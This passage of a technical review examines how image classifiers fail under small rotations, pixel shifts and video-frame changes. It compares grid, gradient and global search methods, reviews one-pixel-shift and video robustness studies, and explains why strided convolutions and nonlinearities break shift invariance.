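In the example, this is 10t − 50|t|. A linear prediction can include the first term but not the second, whatever its slope. In an unmoved picture, every reading point sits exactly on a pixel, so all the kinks occur at the same place. Elsewhere, the reading points cross pixel positions at different amounts of movement. On a 299 × 299 image, a rotation of 0.3° moves a corner by about 1.1 pixels, so a single step of the gradient attack can carry the outermost reading points past a kink, where the slopes it has just computed no longer apply.

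The kink also means that the effects of a rotation and a shift don't simply add up. Suppose the rotation moves the reading point right by half a pixel and the shift moves it left by half a pixel. Together they leave the point where it was, and the value stays at 100. Alone, the rotation lowers the value by 20 and the shift lowers it by 30, so adding the two effects predicts 50. These errors can cancel across the picture, because some pixels raise a class score and others lower it. Bounja and Sakat derived a formula that accounts for both the joint movement and this cancellation.

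ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, was tested on 256 ImageNet-style pictures, with 64 very small combinations of rotation and shift applied to each. Half of the pictures were chosen because the network's decision on them was close. The network's label changed in 3,064 of the 16,384 cases, or 18.7 per cent.

| Method of predicting label changes | Wrong predictions | Setup time per picture |
|---|---|---|
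| Adding separate effects | 11.97% | 0.14 s |
| Joint formula | 10.23% | 0.14 s |
| Finite differences in the same direction | 10.00% | 0.27 s |

The finite-difference method moves the picture slightly in the chosen direction, measures how the class scores change, and extrapolates, so it needs no theory of interpolation. It was slightly more accurate than the formula but took about twice as long to set up. The formula is useful mainly because it explains where the error in the simpler prediction comes from.

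Bounja and Sakat also used the formula to attack 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, applying to each one the small movement that the formula predicted would be most damaging. This changed 51 labels, compared with 41 for the method that adds separate effects. A search based on finite differences also changed 51, although its candidates included the formula's choices.

Correcting for the kink would probably not make a gradient attack effective over a range of ±30°. In another CIFAR-10 test, with very small movements, the correction formula reduced the typical error in predicting the gap between two class scores from 0.195 to 0.117. Most of the remaining error came from the network's nonlinear response, which contributed about four times as much as the interpolation. That response can only become harder to predict over larger movements. The kink also depends on the interpolation rule. Bicubic interpolation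 fits smoother curves through the pixels, and in a control experiment that used it, the first-order effect disappeared.

### How fine the grid needs to be

Yang and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a finer grid to check how many failures a grid misses between its points. The finer grid had 7,500 points, with 75 angles and ten values for each shift, which reduced the spacing from 2° to about 0.8° and from 1.5 pixels to about 0.7.

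The comparison covered nine networks, trained with three methods on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Searching nearly ten times as many grid points found few additional failures. Accuracy fell on all nine networks, by between 0.4 percentage points on SVHN and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where the most affected network went from 68.1 to 65.7 per cent.

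All nine networks were trained on damaging rotations and shifts, which may have smoothed out some of the narrow peaks. The check also provides little evidence about ImageNet, where neighbouring shifts in the grid are much further apart in pixels.

Yang and colleagues also compared grid search with a gradient attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 88.8 per cent under the gradient attack and 64.3 per cent under grid search. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of gradient attacks. The attack took only five steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels each, so it could move at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels from its random start. The network had also been trained to resist this particular attack, using examples found by the same method. Such a short search is a poor way to measure robustness, but it can still be useful for generating training examples.

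### ManiFool, a more successful gradient attack

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, had more success with gradients. Their attack, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label and has no fixed limit on the angle or shift. It starts from the original picture and picks a rival class. It then computes which pixel changes would most quickly close the gap between the two class scores, and finds the combination of small rotation and shifts that comes closest to making those changes. In symbols, if g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels and the columns of J show how each parameter changes the picture, the direction is

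u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg

ManiFool chooses the length of each step to reduce the gap as much as possible. It also adds a fraction of the previous step (momentum), which can carry it past a small rise in the gap. It repeats this until the label changes, does the same for other likely rival classes, and keeps the smallest successful transformation.

Kanbak and colleagues compared their gradient attack, ManiFool, with Manitest, Fawzi and Frossard's grid search, which is certain to find the smallest fooling transformation on its grid. They tested both on 1,000 MNIST digits with a small convolutional network. The score is the average size of the fooling transformations, measured by change in appearance, so a stronger attack has a lower score. For rotations combined with shifts, ManiFool scored 1.40 and took 3.6 seconds per image, while Manitest scored 1.33 and took 23.9 seconds. For shifts alone, ManiFool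 scored 1.68 and Manitest 1.54, in almost equal time.

ManiFool's transformations were only 5 to 9 per cent larger than necessary on average. This doesn't contradict the failure of the other gradient attack, because ManiFool has an easier task. It can keep increasing the transformation until the label changes, whereas an attack with fixed limits has to find a misclassification within them. The average excess can also be small even if ManiFool goes much too far on some images, and a fixed-range test using ManiFool would wrongly count those images as robust.

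The test covers only MNIST, where the loss has fewer peaks than on photographs. Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on ImageNet because Manitest becomes too slow for large networks and many parameters. Engstrom and colleagues object that the loss has so many peaks that it's unclear how close ManiFool comes to the result of a full search.

### Global optimisers

GeoRobust, the box-splitting program by Wang and colleagues, searches the whole range without testing it evenly. It adapts a 1993 algorithm called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". Its main advantage over a grid is how it chooses which boxes to split further.

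Let ℓ(c) be the margin at the centre c of a box, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. Let σ be half the length of the box's longest side. If the margin can't change faster than some constant K per unit of distance, its lowest value anywhere in the box is at least

ℓ(c) − Kσ

Nobody knows K for a large network, so DIRECT looks for boxes that would have the lowest bound for at least one value of K. With a small K, these tend to be boxes whose centres are already bad for the classifier, and with a large K, they tend to be big boxes that the search has barely explored. The algorithm splits at least one of the largest boxes in every round, so it keeps returning to every part of the range and can't get stuck at a low peak in the loss. It also works where the loss has kinks, because it needs a limit on the slope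 but not a well-defined gradient. Wang and colleagues proved that rotation and shifting with bilinear interpolation have such a limit.

They compared GeoRobust with random draws and grids on the ResNet-50 from their grid experiment, with the same limits on rotation, shift and scale.

| Search | Rotation and shift: accuracy | Versions tested | Adding scale: accuracy | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
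| GeoRobust | 46% | about 1,187 | 46% | about 1,295 |
| Random draws | 51% | 6,000 | 49% | 8,000 |
| Grid | 49% | 10,000 | 46% | 100,000 |

With scaling included, the grid took 251 seconds per picture and GeoRobust took 4.5. The accuracy figures make GeoRobust look slightly stronger as an attack than it is, because they are verified accuracies and can count a picture against the classifier before the search has found a failure. The grid and the random draws count only failures they have found. This may explain some of the 3-point difference from the grid for rotation and shift, but the time saving is too large to be explained this way.

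The method's guarantee also depends on having few parameters. After T rounds with n parameters, the best result is within K(T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true worst case, where K is measured after rescaling each parameter's range to length one. Halving that distance takes about eight times as many rounds with three parameters and 16 times as many with four. A pixel attack has so many parameters that the guarantee would be useless.

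Attacks that don't use gradients can still get stuck at a local peak. Barbany Mayor used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the current best transformation and keep any change that makes the result worse for the classifier. In the simplest version, the typical size of a change grows by half after a success and shrinks by about a tenth after a failure. Most changes fail near a local peak, so the size shrinks towards zero and the search stalls, much like a gradient attack. Barbany Mayor observed this and added a rule that restores the original size when it becomes too small.

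### Would more restarts help?

Engstrom and colleagues describe a gradient attack that starts from one random point. One objection is that they should have started it from many points and kept the worst result, as researchers often do with pixel attacks. More starts would find more failures. If the search also counted the starting points as candidate results, enough restarts would match any number of random draws.

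Each run of the gradient attack takes 400 passes, so two runs take slightly more computation than the complete grid of 775. A single run was also less effective than ten random draws on all 13 networks. Instead of restarting, an attacker could use the same 400 passes for 400 more random draws, which would find a failure with q = 0.01 about 98 per cent of the time. Restarts would be worthwhile only if each run did far better than it did in these experiments.

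*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested attacks on a system that finds the corners of a runway in a photograph and calculates the aircraft's position from them. APGD, a standard gradient-based pixel attack that adjusts its own step size, was used to search over rotations of the photographs, and it often did worse than random sampling. GeoRobust, by contrast, found rotations and contrast changes that put the estimated position more than a kilometre off, and it ruled out over 80 per cent of the search range within ten rounds.

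This evidence applies only partly to classifiers, because the system estimates a position rather than a class. Theau and Ducoffe also had to replace the part that calculates the position with a differentiable substitute to obtain gradients. They attribute APGD's failure to the shape of the loss and note that the substitute's median error (6.8 per cent) was close to the original's (5.9 per cent). But the substitute's mean error on the same detected corners was 58.6 per cent, so it was sometimes far off, and misleading gradients from those cases could explain part of the failure.

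Gradients could still help refine the worst point that a grid has found. Results from the finer grid suggest that this might lower accuracy by another percentage point or two on the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues tested. Gradients matter much more when an attack has many parameters. For example, some attacks bend a picture smoothly by moving each pixel a slightly different distance, and no grid could cover all the ways of doing that.

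## One-pixel shifts and video frames: failures without an attacker

Searching for the worst rotation or shift shows what an attacker could do, but ordinary camera movements aren't chosen to cause errors. Azulay and Weiss instead changed every picture by one pixel, in a way they had fixed beforehand, and counted how often a classifier's top answer changed.

### The one-pixel experiment

The experiment used six networks already trained on ImageNet. VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from the software package Keras, and DenseNet-121 and separately trained versions of VGG16 and ResNet-50 came from PyTorch. Each network received pairs of pictures made from 1,000 random ImageNet photographs under four protocols.

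| Protocol | First picture | Change in the second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square from the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 | The square moves one pixel diagonally |
| Black embedding | The whole photograph, shrunk to 100 pixels on its shorter side and placed at random on a black 224 × 224 background | The photograph moves one pixel |
| Inpainted embedding | The same, but with a background of weighted averages of nearby photograph pixels | The photograph moves one pixel |
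| Rescaling | The same as black embedding | The photograph grows by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101 |

A person can't see the difference between the two pictures in a pair. The main measure is the probability that the network's top answer changes. But if two classes are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can swap them, so Azulay and Weiss also measured the average absolute change in the probability of the original top class across all pictures.

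| Network | Answer changes, crop | Answer changes, black | Mean probability change, crop | Mean probability change, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |

The highest rates of changed predictions across the four protocols were close to 30 per cent. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, yet the Keras version's predictions changed more than twice as often under the crop protocol. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error on a rate of 6 per cent is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the gap probably comes from differences in training or in how the two packages prepare pictures.

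A changed answer isn't always a new error. The network may switch from a wrong answer to the right one, or from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy over the whole dataset could therefore stay the same even if 6 per cent of answers changed, so rates of changed answers aren't comparable with the accuracy losses from grid searches.

Shifman and Weiss measured fixed-size crop shifts with and without a search, which shows how much the search adds. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose ResNet-50 label changed.

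| Shift size | Random shift | Most damaging shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 pixels | 6.9% | 21.8% |
| 5 pixels | 7.6% | 25.9% |
| 9 pixels | 8.4% | 30.2% |

The 5.5 per cent figure for a random one-pixel shift is close to the earlier 6.1 per cent. Larger random shifts are only slightly more harmful, but an attacker benefits much more from a larger range. Large pretrained models also change some of their labels when the crop shifts by one pixel.

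### Photographer's bias

Between 5 and 14 per cent of answers changed under the crop protocol, which picks the size and position of each square in the same random way as training does. This result largely answers the objection that the networks might fail only on unfamiliar pictures. The objection applies to the embedding protocols because they surround a small photograph with black, whereas the networks had trained on crops that filled the frame.

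The problem is worse, however, when the input is unfamiliar. Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph and found that a one-pixel change altered about 10 per cent of answers at sizes near 220 pixels. Near 100 pixels, it altered about 30 per cent for the newer networks.

Azulay and Weiss explain why networks don't learn general shift tolerance from ImageNet through photographer's bias, the tendency of people to centre an object and photograph it at a similar size each time. They marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" category and recorded the eyes' positions and the distance between them. Almost all the pictures were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Random cropping varies the framing, but a network can still fit such pictures by learning to tolerate shifts only within a narrow range of positions and sizes.

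Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation by measuring how typical each of 1,000 centre-cropped pictures was. They defined typicality as a picture's average correlation with the ten most similar ImageNet training pictures, based on features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures. For the least typical, the chance of a change approached 30 per cent, even though the pictures had no black border and had not been shrunk into a corner of the frame. All three networks in this test showed nearly the same pattern.

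Unusual pictures are often harder to classify, so their top classes may be closer together in score, and the second measure doesn't fully remove this effect. Suppose only two classes matter and a shift lowers the correct class's lead in score by 1. If the lead was 5, the correct class's probability falls from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent, but if the lead was 1, it falls from 73 to 50 per cent. The same disturbance inside the network therefore changes the probability much more when the network is unsure. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence predicts sensitivity to shifts, but apparently less well than typicality does. This suggests that similarity to the training pictures matters beyond its effect on confidence, though the experiment doesn't separate the two completely.

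Unusual views also cause errors when a camera moves around an object. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine vision models using pictures of household objects taken every 5° around a circle and ordinary videos of objects. They called a view unstable if a model's features changed a lot between it and neighbouring views. Some unstable views were "accidental", meaning that the angle hid the object's shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. Others were just uncommon. On the video frames, the image-and-text model CLIP named the object correctly in 79 per cent of stable views, 68 per cent of uncommon unstable ones and 48 per cent of accidental ones.

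The uncommon views that were unstable differed widely between models. For any two models, on average only 12 per cent of the views that were unstable for at least one were unstable for both. Azulay and Weiss's networks were all trained on ImageNet, while these nine models were trained on several different datasets, which may be why their weak spots differed more. Changing the viewpoint also reveals new surfaces of an object, so this is a harder test than rotating or shifting a flat picture.

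### Successive video frames

Small changes occur naturally between consecutive video frames. Azulay and Weiss included a video of an otter in which a slight change of posture made InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct class drop abruptly. A single video can't show how common such failures are.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, tested 12 convolutional architectures on a large collection of YouTube videos. They trained each architecture twice, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet training, which gave 24 models. They then compared a chosen frame with the five frames before it and the five after it, at 15 frames per second. If x is the chosen frame, x′ a neighbouring one and y the correct label, their measure is

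P(f(x′) = y | f(x) = y)

This is the chance that the model gets the neighbouring frame right, given that it got the first one right. The chance fell as the frames moved further apart in time. The best models lost about 3 per cent at distances of up to 0.3 seconds, according to Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*

Shankar and colleagues pointed out that nobody had checked whether the neighbouring frames looked alike. They had four expert reviewers compare one frame from each video with up to ten frames on either side. The reviewers rejected pairs with significant motion, a significant change in blur or background, or a distinctive feature visible in only one frame. About 81 per cent of the pairs passed. They make up two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, which together contain 3,139 groups of similar frames.

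A group counts as correct only if the classifier labels every frame in it correctly. Across 45 classifiers, the median drop in accuracy from the original frame alone was 16 percentage points on the first test set and 10 on the second. The table shows results for a standard ImageNet network and the best network, a ResNet-152 further trained on video frames.

| Test set and network | Original frame | Worst similar frame |
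|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ResNet-152 | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| YTBB-Robust, ResNet-50 | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| YTBB-Robust, ResNet-152 | 92.9% | 84.7% |

These losses are much larger than 3 per cent mainly because this test counts only the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. Suppose a classifier gets ten frames wrong across ten videos of 20 neighbouring frames each. Its average error is 5 per cent wherever the errors occur, but its worst-frame accuracy is 90 per cent if they are all in one video and zero if there is one in each.

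The worst-frame test is therefore partly a search, although every candidate frame came from a real camera. The worst-frame result is more relevant than the average for a system that might act on any single frame, such as one that brakes a car, while the average is more relevant for a system that classifies one frame chosen at random.

Shankar and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Removing the dissimilar frames reduced the ResNet-152's loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust by only 1.8 points, so large changes between frames weren't the main cause. The losses were similar at different frame rates. Video compression is harder to rule out. Many videos store some frames only as changes from earlier ones, and leaving out these frames reduced the loss from 14.6 to 10.2 points. But leaving out frames also gives the test fewer chances to find a failure, and they don't consider compression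 a significant cause.

### Do video failures come from small shifts?

Gu and colleagues found that models robust to small crop shifts also tended to do well on neighbouring video frames, with a correlation of 0.97 across the 24 models. A crop-shift test is therefore a useful substitute when no suitable video is available. The correlation doesn't show that shifts cause the video failures, because robustness to changes in colour saturation and hue correlated with video performance almost as strongly, at 0.96 and 0.95. More accurate models did better on all of these tests, which could produce high correlations even if the failures had different causes.

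An earlier version of Azulay and Weiss's paper concluded that modern networks were less invariant to translation than older ones. Gu and colleagues found the opposite and attributed the difference to the embedding protocol, which makes test pictures unlike training pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because even under the crop protocol, Keras's ResNet-50 changed its answer nearly three times as often as VGG16, despite being more accurate. Gu and colleagues' comparison is fairer in one respect, because they trained all their models with the same cropping and resizing. They also counted only pictures that the model had initially classified correctly, which leaves out many of the uncertain ones.

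Video failures involve much larger pixel changes than ordinary pixel attacks. Between frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213, while pixel attacks typically allow at most 16. Less than 0.01 per cent of the frame pairs that caused an error were within that limit.

Even similar-looking frames can differ slightly in position, pose, focus, lighting and sensor noise. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) photographed a water bottle twice within a couple of seconds, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network designed for phones, labelled one photograph "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

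Cidon and colleagues photographed the same objects on a computer screen with five phone models. Accuracy was similar on every phone, at 59 to 64 per cent, but for 14 to 17 per cent of the images, the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with another. When they saved the same raw photographs at three JPEG quality settings, so that only the compression differed, the network was right at one setting and wrong at another for 7.6 per cent of them.

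A controlled camera experiment could separate these causes. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced a dataset of 202,000 photographs based on 2,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures, taken with different lighting, shutter speeds, apertures and sensor sensitivities. Turning the camera by a fraction of a degree while keeping those conditions fixed would show how much movement alone contributes.

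### Deployed systems

Many systems first use a detector to draw a box around each object and then pass the contents of the box to a classifier. If the box moves slightly between frames, the classifier receives a shifted crop even when the object and camera are still. Detectors are also sensitive to small shifts. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reports that moving the input by one pixel affected all the main types of detector tested.

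*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) studied traffic-sign recognition on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small, low-power Nvidia computer. It tested three existing systems on still images and then on the full night-time videos from which the stills came. Their scores for finding and labelling signs, out of 100, fell from 90.0 to 60.5, 90.8 to 70.5 and 94.5 to 65.7. Small shifts may account for only a little of the drop, because the still images excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur.

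Their own system enlarges each box by 20 per cent of its size on every side, partly to make the classifier less sensitive to small errors in the box's position. It also locks a sign's label once at least three of the last five classifications agree with enough confidence, and changes it only if strong evidence for another label builds up. Without locking, the label changed in 2.23 per cent of pairs of consecutive frames. Locking reduced this to 0.69 per cent and raised accuracy from 65.2 to 75.3 per cent. Steadier labels aren't necessarily more accurate, however, since adding the same tracking, locking and filtering to one of the existing systems lowered its accuracy from 72.9 to 67.0 per cent.

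Other engineers also plan for flicker. *Albireo* (2026) describes a video detection system for small devices that keeps a recently detected object in its output for up to two frames after the detector misses it. In *Instant Video Models* (2025), Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues added components that steady the output of image networks on video, but they tested these on tasks such as depth estimation and image enhancement, not classification. The review *Deep learning driven colorectal polyp analysis* reports that a detector used in colonoscopy may find a polyp in one frame and miss it in the next as the camera moves, and that researchers have tested few models for consistency over time.

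Medical studies with repeated photographs show that a classifier's result can depend on which picture a doctor uses. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports that a skin-cancer classifier gave inconsistent answers for 24 of 79 lesions with more than one photograph. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*, 79 per cent of patients received the same result from two smartphone pictures taken at one visit. Most disagreements involved the middle category, "indeterminate", and only about 2.5 per cent of patients had one picture rated normal and the other rated precancer or worse.

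*Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* evaluates a classifier that detects plus disease, a sign of serious eye disease in premature infants. The classifier's decision changed within 11 of 84 pairs of successive images, and for one infant with plus disease, it detected the condition in only 5 of 20 images. Repeated medical photographs can differ in angle, magnification and focus, and sometimes in which part of the body is visible, so these rates are probably higher than a shift of a few pixels would cause.

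## Sampling theory: why convolution does not guarantee shift invariance

If a classifier consisted only of convolutions with a stride of one, simple nonlinear functions and a global average, a one-pixel shift would never change its answer. The proof relies on assumptions that real networks don't meet.

### The proof for a stride of one

Take a single row of pixels, with the value f(y) at position y, and a filter ψ. At position x, the convolution produces

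g(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x), summed over all y

Now shift the row t places to the right, so that position y holds the value that used to be at y − t. The output at x becomes

Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x), summed over all y

Write z for y − t. The sum still covers every position, so it equals

Σ f(z) ψ(z − (x − t)) = g(x − t), summed over all z

The new feature map is therefore the old one moved t places. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give this derivation for two-dimensional images. They add that applying a nonlinear function to each value separately preserves the property, because the function treats a value the same way wherever it is. Pooling with a stride of one preserves it too. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the last feature map also moves t places. The global average adds the same numbers in a different order, so neither it nor the class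 scores change.

The proof holds for any filter weights and any image content, so the invariance is full. But the proof assumes that the shift is a whole number of pixels and that the image has no borders, either because it is infinite or because it wraps around.

### Where stride breaks the proof

Networks use stride to reduce computation. If a network shrinks a 224 × 224 image by a factor of 32 in each dimension, its last feature maps have 49 positions each. Without subsampling, they would have 50,176.

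A layer with stride s keeps only the values g(0), g(s), g(2s) and so on from the full feature map g. After a shift of t, it keeps g(−t), g(s − t), g(2s − t) and so on. If t is a multiple of s, these are the same values in new places. Otherwise the layer keeps different entries of g, and their sum can differ too.

Zhang explains the max-pooling example by splitting pooling into a dense maximum and a subsampling step. The dense maximum, with a stride of one and cyclic borders, turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. Keeping every second value then gives either 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1, depending on the starting position, so shifting the input by one pixel switches between the two.

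Strides multiply through a network, so two layers with a stride of two preserve only shifts by multiples of four. Zhang checked this on a VGG network for CIFAR-10 by comparing its feature maps under every cyclic shift. The maps moved exactly with the image until the first subsampling step. After that, they did so only for shifts by multiples of N, which doubled at each of the network's five pooling layers and reached 32, the width of a CIFAR-10 image. By that point, the architecture does not guarantee that the maps will move with the image for any shift that changes it.

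Azulay and Weiss give the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 as 60. Exact invariance therefore holds only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60, which is true of one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 whole-pixel shifts. The smallest nonzero shift of this kind is 60 pixels, about a fifth of the width of the network's 299-pixel input. Vision transformers have a similar problem, because cutting an image into 16-pixel patches works like a stride of 16.

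### The sampling theorem and shiftability

Whether subsampling can change the sum depends on how much fine detail the feature map contains. Any row of values is a combination of waves, with fine detail in the high frequencies. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples exactly determine a signal if all its frequencies are below half the sampling rate.

Above that limit, different waves can produce identical samples if their frequencies differ by a multiple of the sampling rate (*Aliasing in Convnets*, 2025). The stripes 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 have a frequency of half a cycle per pixel, and a stride of two takes half a sample per pixel, so the samples match those of a constant, which has frequency zero. They are 1 1 1 1, or 0 0 0 0 if the stripes move by one pixel.

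Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, studied this problem in wavelet transforms, which separate a signal into coarse and fine detail and subsample each part. They chose a signal whose transform had a single nonzero coefficient. When they shifted the signal by one sample, its transform had many nonzero coefficients, at several levels of detail. They concluded that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling", and proposed a weaker property called shiftability.

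In the form that Azulay and Weiss use, a response r is shiftable if its value at any position x can be calculated from the values the network keeps, at the grid positions xᵢ:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here B is an interpolation function that is the same for every picture. The sampling theorem provides such a function when the frequencies in r are below half the sampling rate. The values that the network keeps still change when the picture moves, but together they always contain enough information to reconstruct the full response.

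Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum of these values doesn't change either. Adding up r over every position gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The first step substitutes the definition, and the second changes the order of summation. The inner sum then covers every position of B, so it equals the same constant K for every grid point. The sum over the grid is therefore the full sum divided by K. The full sum doesn't change under a shift, as proved for a stride of one, so the grid sum doesn't either.

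For example, suppose a feature detector responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its field. With a stride of two, the feature map contains a response only if the eye is on an even pixel. A detector that responds more gradually over several pixels can avoid this, because its feature map contains less fine detail.

Blurring a feature map before subsampling reduces the equivariance error that subsampling adds. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) reports this error as the relative difference between the features of a transformed image and the transformed features of the original. Plain subsampling raised the error from 0.134 to 0.217, but with blurring first it was 0.153.

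### Nonlinearities add new detail

In a purely linear system, enough blurring at the start would prevent aliasing in all later layers, because a linear filter can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in a signal but can't create new ones. But neural networks also contain nonlinear functions, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

Azulay and Weiss show the consequence with a row containing a single bright pixel and a copy of that row shifted by one place. They blur both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, and apply ReLU with a threshold of 5.

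| Step | First row | Its sum | Shifted row | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Subtract 5, then apply ReLU | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

The last row of the paper's table lists 0 and 6, as if values above the threshold passed through unchanged. A ReLU with a bias of −5 would output 0 and 1 instead, but the sums differ in both cases.

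This blur lets through some detail that is too fine for the coarser grid, and the sums of 8 match only because alternate weights have equal totals (1 + 6 + 1 = 4 + 4). But a better blur wouldn't help. Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit. The first row's samples are then a single 1 surrounded by zeros, while the second's are spread out, with none above about 0.64. Both rows still add up to exactly 1, but a threshold between 0.64 and 1 removes all of the second row and leaves part of the first.

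ReLU creates fine detail because it puts a sharp corner in a smooth curve. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) uses a sine wave to explain the same problem in networks that generate sound. Written as a sum of waves, the result of applying ReLU to a sine wave is

max(0, sin ωt) = 1/π + ½ sin ωt − (2/π)(⅓ cos 2ωt + ¹⁄₁₅ cos 4ωt + ¹⁄₃₅ cos 6ωt + …)

The series of frequencies that ReLU produces never ends, so no finite sampling rate can capture it exactly. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, point out that temporarily increasing the resolution before applying ReLU can therefore reduce aliasing but not eliminate it. A polynomial adds only a limited range of frequencies. For example, squaring sin ωt gives ½ − ½ cos 2ωt, whose highest frequency is twice the original. The shift-invariant network AFC uses polynomials for this reason.

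The proof for a stride of one allowed nonlinear functions because a whole-pixel shift at full resolution gives ReLU the same numbers in new places. After a stride of two, a one-pixel shift of the picture is only half a step on the coarser grid, so ReLU receives values from between the old samples. Nonlinear functions applied to individual samples don't commute with such fractional shifts, as Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*.

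Even a network with a stride of one throughout is exactly invariant to a one-pixel shift but not to a half-pixel shift. This matters because, as Michaeli and colleagues note, a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels.

A network could in principle learn to blur its own feature maps. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) observes that the new high frequencies do no harm until the next subsampling step, so filters in between could remove them. But some of the shortcut connections in residual networks subsample with a 1 × 1 filter. This filter has one weight per feature map and multiplies every frequency by the same amount, so it can't learn to blur. Earlier layers could compensate, but only by removing detail that the network might need elsewhere.

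Aliasing can be large even if only one kind of layer causes it. *UNet-AF* (2026) describes an image-processing network designed to avoid aliasing throughout. Replacing any one of its anti-aliasing layers with a version prone to aliasing reduced equivariance by about 40 decibels, which on the usual scale is a roughly 10,000-fold increase in squared error.

### From changed features to changed labels

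Sampling theory shows that a small shift can change a network's features, but not how often the label changes. That frequency depends on the learned weights, the image and the gap between the top two class scores. In Azulay and Weiss's crop experiment, most labels stayed the same after a one-pixel shift, even though the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

To find where in a network the sensitivity arises, Azulay and Weiss trained new classification layers, called readouts, on features from different depths of three networks already trained on ImageNet. They moved the crop by one pixel and counted how often each readout's top answer changed. It changed less than 5 per cent of the time for readouts from early layers, and more often for those from deeper layers.

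This is what the theory predicts, since deeper features have passed through more subsampling and nonlinear functions. But features also become more specialised with depth, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The early readouts are probably much less accurate, so their stability doesn't make them better classifiers.

Azulay and Weiss also plotted feature maps while an object moved vertically through a picture. VGG16's final map was blurred, and its sum stayed roughly constant. In ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2, the final maps had sharp responses at one position and none at another. One picture is only an illustration, and blurred final maps don't guarantee stable labels. Under the crop protocol, the predicted labels of the PyTorch versions of VGG16 and ResNet-50 changed about equally often.

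### Position information from zero padding

Borders cause a separate problem, even with a stride of one. A filter near the edge needs values from outside the image. Most networks fill these in with zeros, so the filter can respond differently there.

Taking the maximum of a convolution's output over all positions does not guarantee shift invariance, because pixels can move out of the frame. For example, a filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, with zeros beyond the edge, turns the row 0 0 0 0 9 into 0 0 0 9 0, which has a maximum of 9. The same filter moves the bright pixel in 9 0 0 0 0 out of the frame, leaving all zeros. The maximum therefore depends on which side the pixel was on.

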